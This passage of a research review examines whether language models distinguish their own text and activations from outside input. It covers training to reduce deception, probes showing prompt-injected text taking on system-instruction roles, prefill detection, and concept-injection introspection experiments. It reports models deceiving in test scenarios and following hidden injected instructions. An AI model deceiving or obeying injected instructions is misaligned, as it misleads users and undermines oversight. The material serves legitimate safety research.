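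It is also uncertain whether greater overlap caused the honesty. In Gemma, deception fell by more than 90 percentage points while the average difference in the feedforward layers stayed at 0.527. Carauleanu and colleagues then measured the attention layers, where the difference had fallen from 11 to 7.67. The model may have learned to recommend to Bob the room it would recommend to itself. That answer is honest in the burglar scenario but would be wrong wherever Bob needs something different. Training on pairs such as "Bob" and "Alice" would test whether the self prompt matters.

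Carauleanu and colleagues raise two further objections. The first is that a model might deceive itself, so that its false statements no longer conflict with its internal state. They answer that false beliefs would probably harm its performance. The second is that a model might learn to treat the training pairs as a special case, which they would counter with rephrased and translated prompts. Both replies are still predictions. For future work, they suggest testing models trained to hide their intentions for long periods.

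The same paper applies the method to a game in which one agent knows the location of a goal and can lure a follower into a trap. The "self" activations come from moments when the follower is out of sight, and the "other" activations come from the same observation with the follower added. After training, the agent behaved much like one that had never had a reason to deceive. A simple explanation is that the agent had become less sensitive to the follower's presence, since an agent that ignores its follower has no reason to visit the trap.

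In both experiments, the loss brings together activations for prompts about "you" and prompts about Bob, which are the columns of the earlier table, not the rows. Both kinds of prompt are outside text, and the same model computes all the activations. A model could therefore represent itself and Bob identically and still carry a reliable signal of which component computed each activation. It could also represent the two differently without carrying that signal. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* reports that shared representations of self and other can develop in small networks trained on a cooperative game, without a loss that requires them, but this result also concerns what the activations represent, not which component computed them.

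Carauleanu and colleagues suggest an extension that uses a chat's "assistant" and "user" tags as the self and the other. This would bear more directly on the question of source, because the tags indicate who wrote each message. Li and colleagues found that about half of the models they tested represent their own messages differently from the same text under another role. Training a model to remove that difference might make it less able to recognise its own messages. Researchers could check this by running Li and colleagues' tests before and after the training.

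## Does a language model distinguish its own words from words supplied to it?

Every chat with a language model involves shared computation. The same layers process the user's messages, tool results and the model's own earlier replies as one sequence of tokens. To continue the conversation sensibly, the model has to treat a question differently from an answer it has already given. As the first section explained, this is easier than telling self from other in a shared layer, because only the words come from outside and the model computes all the activations itself.

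A language model receives its own words as input, just as it receives words from others. At each step, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one according to these probabilities and adds it to the input. If a person typed the same token in the same place, the network would compute the same activations, apart from rounding errors. The activations therefore contain no record of who chose the token, and the model can only infer authorship from how well the words fit what it would have written.

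Suppose a language model and another writer are each equally likely to supply the next word. If the model would have chosen this word with a probability of 50% and the other writer with a probability of 1%, the chance that the model wrote it is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.01), or 98%. If both would have chosen it with a probability of 50%, the word gives no evidence of who wrote it. This is an example of the limit described in the section on training, that no reader can separate two sources that produce the same distribution.

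Authorship also differs from role, which is the position a text occupies in the conversation. In a prefill, someone else writes the start of the model's reply, so the text has the model's role but a different author. When a user pastes in an answer the model wrote in an earlier chat, the text has the user's role even though the model wrote it.

### Which role a text appears to have

Chat software marks each role with tags, special tokens at the start and end of a message. Ordinary conversations can't show whether a model's activations follow the tags, because a user's message has user tags and also reads like a user's message. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated these cues by placing the same passages of ordinary web text in the tags of each of five roles: system instructions, user, the model's private reasoning, the model's reply and tool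 output. They trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the role from a token's activation. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

Ye and colleagues first applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning tokens an average 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's tokens and 5% for the tokens in the model's reply. A probe trained only on web text therefore also worked on a real conversation.

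When the researchers removed all the tags, the figure for the reasoning tokens only fell to 83%. When they placed the whole conversation in user tags, it was 85% again, and the probe gave the same tokens only a 2% probability of being the user's. In a larger test of 200 real conversations and four models, users' messages placed in tool tags still had a 76–88% probability of being the user's, and at most a 20% probability of being tool output.

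These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who found that 13 of 25 models represented the same text differently in different roles. Using the same text kept the style constant, so the tag was the main cue left. Ye and colleagues tested text whose style conflicted with its tag, and style had the larger effect.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the models encode style and tags as one signal. Their probe results support only the narrower claim that style moves the activations along the same directions as the tags do. The true tag might still be readable along other directions, which a probe trained on every combination of style and tag could test. Position also competes with the tags. The later a token came in the context, the less likely the probe was to classify it as a system instruction, and adding system tags made no difference.

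A model can therefore assign misleading text the wrong role, and the more strongly the probe assigned the text that role, the more often the model acted on it. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) reused the probes on two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, to measure how much untrusted text in a prompt resembled system instructions inside the model. Prompts with a hidden instruction that the model went on to follow scored higher than harmless prompts in 82% of comparisons for Qwen and 80% for Gemma. When the model did not follow the hidden instruction, the figures were 63% and 76%.

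The link between perceived role and behaviour appears in newer models, although it is weak in Gemma. Gupta and Tembey describe their version of the method as exploratory and warn that differences in wording or length could also explain the scores. Editing the role directions and measuring how behaviour changes, as Li and colleagues did for a model's own messages, would give stronger evidence.

A shared layer could have the same weakness. Even if training gave A's signals a reliable marker, later layers might rely more on a signal's content than on the marker, and classify B's signal as A's whenever the content resembled A's. Copies of one model would be especially easy to confuse because they tend to write in the same style.

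### More certainty on its own text

A model might have no internal label for "I wrote this" and still behave differently after its own words. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a difference in the model's uncertainty about the next token. They measured it by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible token, and H is measured in nats. If two tokens are equally likely, H = 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, H = 0.06.

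For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own replies and 1.74 nats on web text. This comparison alone is weak evidence about authorship, because web pages differ from chat replies in many ways. G. and Lindsey therefore had Llama and four other chat models answer the same 20 questions, then measured Llama's entropy as it read each answer. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers, whether they appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or without any chat format. Placing its answers in the assistant's turn lowered the entropy further.

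When G. and Lindsey repeated the test with all five models as readers, each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers were simply easier to predict, the other models would also have had their lowest entropy on Llama's answers. Each model still had its lowest entropy on its own text when all five wrote as pirates or as scientists.

The difference between a model's own text and other models' text grew with model size, from close to zero at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The experiments by Xu and Flamant and colleagues in earlier sections used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models might have a stronger cue to whose text they are reading.

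G. and Lindsey tested four versions of OLMo-3-32B, an open model with released checkpoints from different stages of training, to find out when the effect appears. The base model had learned only to predict text. The other three versions came from successive stages of further training: supervised fine-tuning on example replies, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning that rewarded answers software could check. Each version read its own text and text from other models.

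| Training completed | Entropy on own text, in the assistant's turn | Entropy on own text, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | About the same as on others' text | About the same as on others' text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Lower | Higher |
| DPO | Lower | Lower |
| Reinforcement learning | Lower, by a wider margin | Lower, by a wider margin |

After supervised fine-tuning, the effect depended on the role tag. DPO removed this dependence. Neither stage required training on text the model had just written, and G. and Lindsey find it surprising that both contributed. They suggest that training on assistant turns raises the model's confidence on those turns. With more confident predictions, the model assigns higher probability to its own text, which raises its confidence further.

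The effect is emergent in the sense of the first section, because nobody trained the models to identify their own text. But it depends on a model's usual style of writing, not on whether the model wrote the text. In these tests, software fed the model's finished answers back to it as input, and by the argument above, its activations would have been the same if a stranger had typed them.

### Surprise as a cue

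One explanation for the lower entropy is that a model tracks how surprising its input is. The surprise of a token is S = −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token given a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one given 1% has 4.6 nats. When a model reads text sampled from its own predictions, the average surprise equals the entropy of those predictions. When it reads text from another writer, the average surprise is usually higher than the entropy.

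G. and Lindsey tested how surprise affects the next prediction by keeping a context fixed and changing one token. For example, after the same opening words, they added the most likely next word in one run and a less likely but sensible word in another. They then compared the entropy before the added token, H, with the entropy after it, H′. Across many contexts, the relative change roughly followed a straight line:

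(H′ − H)/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

The term a measures how strongly the model's entropy responds to excess surprise, and β is the change in entropy when a token is exactly as surprising as expected. For example, if a = 0.2, β = 0 and H = 1, a token with a surprise of 3 raises the entropy by 40%, to 1.4. The value of a was similar for the base model on web text and for the chat model both on web text and in a chat. But β was near zero on web text and strongly negative in a chat, so in a chat the entropy fell even after a token with the expected surprise.

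A model therefore already learns to react to surprise from ordinary text prediction. The base model also became steadily more certain when the software kept picking its most likely tokens. Chat training added a general drop in entropy that depends on the format of the conversation.

These measurements don't show that the network has an internal signal for surprise. To look for one, G. and Lindsey grouped activations by the surprise of the incoming token and averaged each group. The averages formed a curve ordered from low surprise to high. Pushing the activations towards the high-surprise end raised the entropy of the model's output, and pushing them towards the low-surprise end lowered it, so this representation has a causal effect on the output.

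The same method found a representation of entropy itself, but moving the activations along almost all of its range, from 0 to 0.93 nats, changed the model's entropy in a chat by only 0.04 nats. A probe could read both quantities, but only one had much influence on the model's output. The directions for these quantities also changed almost completely when G. and Lindsey replaced the model's replies in a conversation with those of a much smaller model. This suggests that the model's activations can be used to tell whether it wrote the text. The two sets of replies presumably also differed in quality, so authorship may not be the only cause.

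The surprise signal works like the comparator in the previous section and has the same weakness. Someone else's text causes no surprise if the model would have predicted it, and the model's own output causes surprise when it includes an unlikely token.

### Checking a reply against a plan

A chat model often settles on the content of its reply before it writes the first word. G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 replies to each request. In all eight subject areas, the chat model chose the same topic across replies far more often than the base model.

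G. and Lindsey then tested what happens when a reply departs from this plan. For example, they took the opening "Haggis is" from the model's own answer to a request to describe haggis, and placed it after both that request and the open request about food. In every subject area, the chat model's entropy after the opening was higher when the request was open. The base model showed the reverse, presumably because the opening narrowed a choice that was still open.

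Familiar wording alone can't explain this result, since the wording was the same in both cases. But haggis is an unlikely answer when the model was about to choose another food, and that unlikelihood could still explain the result.

G. and Lindsey also asked Llama to judge explicitly whether researchers had written the beginning of its reply. They told it that there was a 50% chance they had, and asked it to answer a question before giving its verdict. To see what the verdict depended on, they used activation patching on the KV cache, replacing the keys and values stored for the words of the question with those from a different question and leaving the entries for the reply unchanged.

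In one direction, the model chose a food freely and correctly reported that nobody had prefilled its answer. After the researchers replaced the entries for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis", it reported a prefill. The researchers tried several starting times for the patch. At least one reversed the model's report in each of the eight subject areas, but the earliest worked in only five.

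The researchers also tested the reverse by prefilling an answer about haggis to the open question. In the five areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model gave the "prefilled" verdict a probability of 56–99%. Patching in the matching question reduced this probability to 16% for the chemical elements and below 1% for the other four areas.

G. and Lindsey interpret the patched entries as a stored intention that the model compares with the reply, but the patch also replaces the question. A reader with no intention who saw a request to describe haggis followed by a passage about pizza would also suspect interference. The experiment therefore shows that the verdict depends on information stored at the question, but not whether that information is a plan or just the content of the question. Patching between two runs with the same open-ended question but different planned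 foods would help determine which it is.

The experiment also shows why a model's explanation of its verdict is poor evidence of how it reached that verdict. In one transcript, Llama's answer was that it suspected a prefill because the first sentence was more poetic than its usual tone. The researchers had instructed it to look for changes of style, so it could have produced this explanation even if something else had determined the verdict.

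### Separate routes for reacting and reporting

Two results suggest that the model does not notice a prefill through the surprise signal, and that separate mechanisms explain its entropy and its verdict. In the first, patching the question changed the verdict even when the researchers did it after the reply was complete, just before the model began to analyse the reply. The reply's tokens had already affected entropy by then, so at least part of the comparison behind the verdict must happen when the model needs an answer.

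G. and Lindsey also tested which directions carry the information. At each layer, they calculated how the patch changed the output of attention, then split this change into the part within the directions they had found for entropy and surprise and the part outside them. Adding only the part within those directions left the verdict as it was before the patch, while adding only the part outside them reproduced the patch's full effect.

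This is good evidence that the verdict doesn't depend on the surprise representation they identified, but it could still depend on a different representation of surprise outside those directions. The test also covered only simple questions and one model, which was well behind the best models of its time. G. and Lindsey point out that agents read long stretches of tool output between their own words, and that nobody knows how recognition works in that setting.

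The result means that researchers studying a shared layer shouldn't rely on one measure. A component could respond differently to external activations without being able to report them, or it might report them correctly through a check that runs only when someone asks.

### Planting an intention

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether a model consults its earlier activations. He asked one of Anthropic's Claude models to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but prefilled its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The model usually called it an accident.

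Lindsey then repeated the conversation with concept injection. To get a vector for the concept of bread, he recorded the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted its average activations for other words. He added this vector to the activations at the sentence before the prefilled word. The model now often accepted "bread" as its own choice, and sometimes invented a reason for it.

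Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, three controls narrowed down the cause:

- Injecting the vector for a different word did not have the same effect, so the model wasn't simply reacting to a disturbance.
- Injecting the right vector after the prefilled word, at the question about whether it was an accident, did not work either.
- Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, so the injection had not just overwritten the text.

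The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the experiment, and weaker in most others. It was also strongest when Lindsey injected the vector slightly past the middle of the network. Injecting it about two thirds of the way through, which worked best for getting a model to report an injected concept, had no effect here.

Lindsey suggests that a model might recognize its own words using attention heads that compare intention with output. The query would represent the word that appeared, and the keys of earlier tokens would represent the word the model had been about to produce. A good match would indicate that the model had intended the word. Such a head would be a comparator that uses the KV cache as its private record.

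The injection might also work without any stored intention. If the vector made the sentence seem related to bread, the model could recompute what it would have said and find "bread" plausible. The model's ability to copy the sentence correctly doesn't rule this out, because a model can copy words whose meaning has shifted. Lindsey describes these two explanations as ends of a spectrum, since a model can draw on anything from the raw words to a late-layer prediction.

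On either explanation, the model treated a vector supplied by an experimenter as evidence of its own intention. Its check could detect external words by comparing them with its activations, but it could not detect that the activations themselves were external. If layers were shared and a partner's activations reached the same positions, the model might accept the partner's plan as its own. Xu's receivers named their partner's priority about as often as their own, as if something like this had happened.

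### Is familiarity enough?

A model might do all of this without representing itself. Its own text is familiar to it, and it may identify any familiar text as its own. Researchers usually measure familiarity by perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable. Perplexity is e raised to the average surprise per token, so if a model gives every token in a text a probability of 25%, the perplexity is 4.

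The sceptic's case is easiest to test when a model is given a text without the conversation that produced it, and so has no stored plan to use. *AwarenessBench* (2026) describes this kind of self-recognition as inference from statistical regularities rather than recall. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) studied it in a small chat model from Meta.

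They showed the model one text at a time, with the instructions for writing it, and asked whether the model was the author. Their score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after a human's. The table compares this score with the base model's score and with the score of a rule that always picks the text with the lower perplexity for the chat model.

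| Kind of text | Lower-perplexity rule | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights of news articles | 80% | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence news summaries | 54% | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Summaries and facts from Wikipedia | 64% | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of a given text | 99% | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model scored above chance in three of the four cases, but usually below what perplexity alone would have achieved. In a version of the task where the model chose between two texts, its choices correlated only weakly with perplexity (at most 0.16). The model evidently made little use of perplexity, even where it was a nearly perfect cue.

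Perplexity isn't always a good cue, either. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) tested it on news summaries. For Llama models that couldn't see the original prompt, perplexity did not consistently do better than chance. For Ministral-3-8B, human summaries tended to have lower perplexity than the model's own.

Ackerman and Panickssery also found an internal direction linked to claims of authorship. They took 290 pairs of texts that the model had judged correctly and subtracted its average activations on the human texts from its average activations on its own texts. Adding this "self" vector at layers 14 to 16 could make the model claim almost any text as its own, and subtracting it could have the opposite effect. Removing the vector's direction from the activations reduced claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%. The removal didn't affect answers to unrelated questions, so the vector doesn't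 just represent a general tendency to agree.

The vector also affected how the model read a text. When the researchers added it only to the text's tokens, not at the point where the model answers, the model became more likely to claim to have written the text. The vector could also change which of two texts the model picked as its own.

This counts against perplexity as the explanation, but a broader kind of familiarity could still explain the result. The texts that activated the vector most strongly were cheerful and conversational, while those at the opposite end were unpleasant or technical, so the vector may detect text that sounds like a chat assistant. When Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own writing from human writing, but it largely lost the ability to tell its own from that of other chat models. A model that can recognise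 an assistant's writing will often identify its own correctly when the only alternative is human writing.

The base model used length as a cue, but in the wrong direction. Its own texts were longer than the human ones, and it took the longer texts for someone else's. In the terms of the first section, it could separate the two sources but not classify them relative to itself, which recognition also requires. The chat model got the direction right, which Ackerman and Panickssery attribute to its experience with its own kind of output during chat training.

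G. and Lindsey suggest that their two routes could reconcile the findings. A model's entropy would depend on surprise, which is close to perplexity, while its explicit answers would depend on something else. This fits the evidence, but the explicit answers also came from different tasks. Llama3-8b judged isolated texts and could use only style and content. In the prefill experiments, the model had the activations from the earlier conversation and could compare them with its reply.

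Familiarity therefore can't be ruled out in general, and for words it is partly unavoidable. The activations don't record who chose a token, so every method of recognising authorship has to rely on how likely the model was to choose it. A model can compare the text with its general style, but another model could learn to recognise that style too. A prediction stored before the text arrived is better evidence of a self-other distinction, because it is private to the model that made it. Lindsey's experiment is the strongest sign that some models use such a prediction, because he changed the earlier activations while keeping the text the same.

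In a shared layer, a partner's activations might reveal their origin in ways that words can't, because they can put the receiver in a state that no text would produce. But if the partner is a copy of the receiver, its activations may be exactly what the receiver would have computed, and then they wouldn't reveal their origin.

### Remembering who supplied a word

In everyday use, a model needs to identify who said something earlier more often than it needs to recognise a style. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* tested this on six open models with a task from human memory research. In some trials, the model received a pair of words and had to repeat the second, while in others it received only the first word and made up the second. It then had to report whether it had been given the second word or had made it up.

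As the first section noted, when the question came immediately, the models scored 100% on the words they had made up. They only had to check whether the prompt contained a second word, which they could do without any trace of having produced a word themselves.

Another weakness of the perfect score is that a model that always answers "from myself" also gets 100% on its own words. The models did tend towards this answer, and one, Gemma 3 12B, was right about only 47.9% of the supplied words in one version of the task. Other researchers have designed tests to account for this problem. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models judged texts by all ten. A model that always denied authorship would score 90%, so this was the baseline. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to genuine and altered conversations, so a model that always gives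 the same answer scores 50%.

In the second, harder reality-monitoring experiment, the models completed a whole block of word pairs before answering the questions about source. Without feedback, accuracy on their own words fell to 38%, while accuracy on supplied words was 76%. The average, 57%, is a little above the 50% expected from guessing. Most models had switched to attributing words to an outside source.

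Researchers can separate such a bias from real discrimination with a measure called d′. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the model's evidence for its own words and its evidence for supplied words. A value of 0 means the model can't tell them apart. Most of the models scored close to 0. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which scored about 2.0 for the shorter block and 1.6 for the longer one. A d′ of 2 corresponds to 84% accuracy with an unbiased threshold, as in the earlier example of a source vector.

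Both parts of the experiment took place in one conversation, so a model could in principle still look up who had supplied each word. The low scores therefore show only that most of the models failed to retrieve or use this information, not that it was missing. When Gemma 3 12B received feedback after each answer on whether it was right, its d′ fell to about −0.95 for the shorter block. A negative value means that the model was separating the two sources but giving them the wrong labels, much as the Llama base model did with text length.

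## Can a language model notice activations placed in it from outside?

When Lindsey added the concept of bread to a model's activations before a prefilled "bread", the model accepted the word as its own choice. It gave no sign of noticing that its activations had changed, but he hadn't asked whether they had. He did ask in another experiment from the same paper, and other researchers have since repeated that test on open models.

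These experiments are the closest single-model equivalent of two models sharing a layer. An experimenter takes the place of the partner model and puts activations that the model did not compute into its residual stream, while leaving the text unchanged. Most of the models were not trained for this task, so the results mainly show what models can do with ordinary training.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

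Lindsey told a Claude model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half of the trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. In the injection trials, he added a concept vector v to the residual stream h at one layer:

h ← h + αv

The vector v is the activations for a word minus the average for other words, as in the prefill experiment. It is multiplied by a strength α and added to the model's state at every token, from just before the question to the end of the reply. If the activations for "bread" are (3, 1) and the average for other words is (1, 1), v is (2, 0), and a strength of 2 adds (4, 0) to the state at each of those tokens.

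A trial counted as a success only if the reply made sense, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer. For Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. Most other Claude models succeeded less often. In 100 control trials without an injection, the public versions of these models never claimed to detect anything. Some versions trained to avoid refusals gave many false alarms, and base models gave false alarms at least as often as they correctly identified an injected concept.

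It matters whether a model claims to detect an injected concept before or after mentioning it, because its output becomes part of its input. In one trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its state as its "typical amphitheaters", and then reversed its answer. By then, anyone reading the reply could have guessed the injected concept. When the claim comes first, nothing in the text so far indicates that this is an injection trial, so the claim must depend on the activations. Naming the concept afterwards is less impressive because the injected vector pushes the model towards that word anyway.

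Most trials failed even at the best setting. The model did not notice weak vectors, and strong ones dominated its reply. With a strong "dust" vector, it described a speck of dust as if it could see it. At intermediate strengths, a concept could shape the reply without the model noticing. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". An external activation can evidently influence a model's output in ways the model cannot report, as when the receiver in a coupled system adopts its partner's priorities.

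### Telling an injected concept from an input

A vector made from a model's response to text might make the model hallucinate more text. Lindsey tested this by injecting an unrelated concept at the tokens of a sentence, then asking the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but all the Claude models could do both tasks well above chance, so the injection had not overwritten the sentence.

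Lindsey suggests that the two requests make the model use different attention heads, some retrieving the words from early layers and others retrieving more abstract content from later ones. This keeps the concept separate from the text but does not mark it as external, since the model reported an experimenter's vector as the word it was thinking about.

The separation is less reliable in models that read images. As described earlier, Gemma-3-27B often named an injected concept as a thought when it was shown a blank grey image, but rarely when it was shown an unrelated object. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also found that the model was more likely to mistakenly report the concept as visible when the injected vector was longer. It never did so when the vector was 10% as long as the activation it was added to, but did in 22.7% of trials at 20% and in 51% at 40%.

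Where the concept was injected also mattered. When the researchers added it to the image tokens, the model could report seeing the object but rarely or never reported an injection. Injecting vectors for absent objects made the model mention those objects in up to 87% of its captions of real photographs. With a reworded prompt, the model also reported an injected thought for 93% of ordinary pictures, although nothing had been injected. The "thoughts" it reported were associations with the pictures, such as "temptation" for an apple. If the same holds in a shared layer, a receiver might judge a signal's source by where it arrives and how strong it is, regardless of which component computed it.

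### Could it be a bias towards "yes"?

Adding any large vector might make a model more likely to answer "yes". Lindsey asked unrelated questions whose answer was "no" and found no increase in "yes" answers. He also considered that the model might claim a detection so that it could talk about the concept. He invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and it still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.

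Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked questions closer to the original one. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At many layers, a model was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. This counts against self-other distinction, because a model that had located the disturbance in its own activations should answer the two questions differently.

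The bias also extended to strange claims. At one setting, Qwen reported feeling that it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It answered "yes" to the real question more often than that at the same setting, so the bias doesn't explain the whole effect. But most controls ask only simple factual questions, which would have missed much of the bias.

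A question without a yes-or-no answer avoids the problem, because a general push towards "yes" can't explain why a model picks the correct label from a list. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three models a prompt with ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the changed token or answer "none".

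| Model | Right token after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten tokens would give 10%, so the models had information about where the change was, although Llama often reported a change when there was none. The researchers had selected the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so accuracy for an arbitrary vector would probably be lower. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that answers to a yes-or-no question partly reflected a general shift towards "yes", but that a harder task with ten sentences still showed an effect.

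### Removing the vector before asking

In Lindsey's main experiment, the vector is still present while the model answers. A receiver in a coupled system may need to recognise external activations that arrived earlier. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Latent Introspection* with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers. They added a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the first message and a fixed reply to it. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message.

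The text and weights were the same as in a control trial, so only the KV cache could carry the difference. The changed residual stream had produced different keys and values for the earlier tokens, from the injection layers upwards. To answer "yes" correctly, the model had to attend to those entries when it read the question and extract the effect of the injection. Similar changes could remain in the Bicameral Model's KV cache after its gate closes.

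When the prompt gave no further explanation, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% in control trials and 0.3% after an injection. The researchers then used a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which word is most likely at that point. Signs of the injection appeared around layer 48, peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100%, and weakened sharply in the last two or three layers. The cache had therefore carried information about the injection, but little of it affected the answer.

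Adding a document to the prompt raised the probability of "yes" after an injection to 39.9%, compared with 0.8% in control trials. The document explained how the KV cache makes earlier states available and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Results with other prompts are evidence against the explanation that the model needed to learn what to look for. When the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", balanced accuracy was 68% without any document and 84% with meaningless filler text.

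Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that chat training may teach models to deny having internal states. If so, asking about injected thoughts would trigger the denial unless the document overcame it, but asking about salience would not. The salience question may also be closer to something the model already computes. The researchers tested neither explanation. The document doesn't help every model, and it lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

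Injection hardly changed the model's answers to factual questions with obvious answers, which is evidence against a general bias towards "yes". But it raised the probability of "yes" to questions that often confuse people, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, this increase was larger than the increase for the question about injection.

The results provide even less evidence about attribution. In another version of the prompt, the researchers falsely told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights to favour a concept. The model did about as well as when they told it the truth, which suggests that it could not tell what kind of intervention they had made. It was most accurate when asked only whether a concept was prominent, a question it could answer correctly while treating the concept as its own.

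### How the network detects a change

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of Gemma-3-27B that produce the answer. They used transcoders, the substitutes for feedforward blocks described in the section on tracing, and found the following sequence:

1. The researchers add a concept vector at layer 37 of 62.
2. In the next few layers, many features become more active as the injection gets stronger. The researchers call them evidence carriers. Different vectors activate different ones.
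3. The evidence carriers suppress a smaller group of features at layer 45 and above. These "gate" features normally promote the answer "No". Unlike the gate in the Bicameral Model, they do not control how much of an external signal enters.
4. With the gate features suppressed, the model can answer "Yes".

A simplified example shows why two stages help. Suppose x is the size of an injection along one direction, with x = 0 when there is none. One evidence carrier computes ReLU(x), and another computes ReLU(−x). A gate feature computes

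g = ReLU(10 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

At x = 0, g is 10 and the model outputs "No". At both x = 6 and x = −6, g falls to 4, so the network responds to a change in either direction. A single feature that only rises or only falls with x could not do this.

Macar and colleagues tested the sequence by changing the features. When they kept the injection but reset the strongest gate features to their control-trial values, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gate features' values from an injection trial into a control trial, the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of cases. Removing the evidence carriers' response roughly doubled the activity of the strongest gate feature. No small group of carriers affected detection much by itself, so the evidence seems to be spread over many features.

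More specific evidence against the objection about "yes" comes from pairs of concepts that the model often detected. In 23.3% of cases, both the difference between the two concept vectors and its opposite triggered detection. This could not happen if detection depended only on how far a vector pointed along a fixed "yes" direction, because one of the two would push towards "yes" and the other away from it. The features that most directly promoted "Yes" also had almost no causal effect.

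Zou, Sun and colleagues found a related division among attention heads. One group of heads in the middle layers affected whether a model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped determine which token it named. When the researchers combined the first group's outputs from an injection at one token with the later heads' outputs from an injection at another, the model usually named the token that matched the later heads' outputs. Macar and colleagues found no individual head that mattered in Gemma-3-27B. The two findings are compatible because the models and tasks differed, but neither circuit is likely to be the only one.

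### Which training produces the ability

The base version of Gemma-3-27B reported detecting a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B at successive stages of training to find out when a model learns to tell the two cases apart. OLMo still could not do so after supervised fine-tuning, but it could after the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO).

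The researchers then trained the fine-tuned version further in several ways. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so zero means the model can't tell an injection from a control trial.

| Further training | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| DPO on pairs of replies | +14.4 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| Imitating only the better replies | −13.5 |
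| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

DPO's comparison between better and worse replies seems to matter, since training the model to imitate the better ones had the opposite effect. The training data did not need to cover any particular subject. Nobody had trained the model to detect injections, so the ability is emergent in the sense of the first section, but it is unknown why DPO produces it. In Gemma, the gate features responded much more weakly in the base model, so later training appears to build part of the mechanism.

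Sensitivity to changed activations may begin earlier in training. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations at one sentence and asked eight models which sentence it was. They used either dropout, which sets random activations to zero, or random noise. The models often answered perfectly, and OLMo models acquired this ability in pre-training. Perhaps pre-training makes a model sensitive to disturbances, and DPO teaches it when to say "no". But the tasks also differed, since a model can choose a disturbed sentence without deciding whether anything happened at all.

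Chat training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that is linked to refusing requests, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. This supports the idea that learned denials suppress some reports. Such suppression may also explain the weakening that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw in the last layers, but they did not test whether the same features are responsible.

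In another test, Macar and colleagues trained a single vector, present in every run, to help the model report injections. Detection of concepts not used in training rose by 74.7 percentage points, without false alarms. A small adjustment can therefore make the reports far more reliable. But they trained the vector on examples labeled with whether a concept had been injected, so the improvement doesn't show that training on a shared task would teach a model the same distinction.

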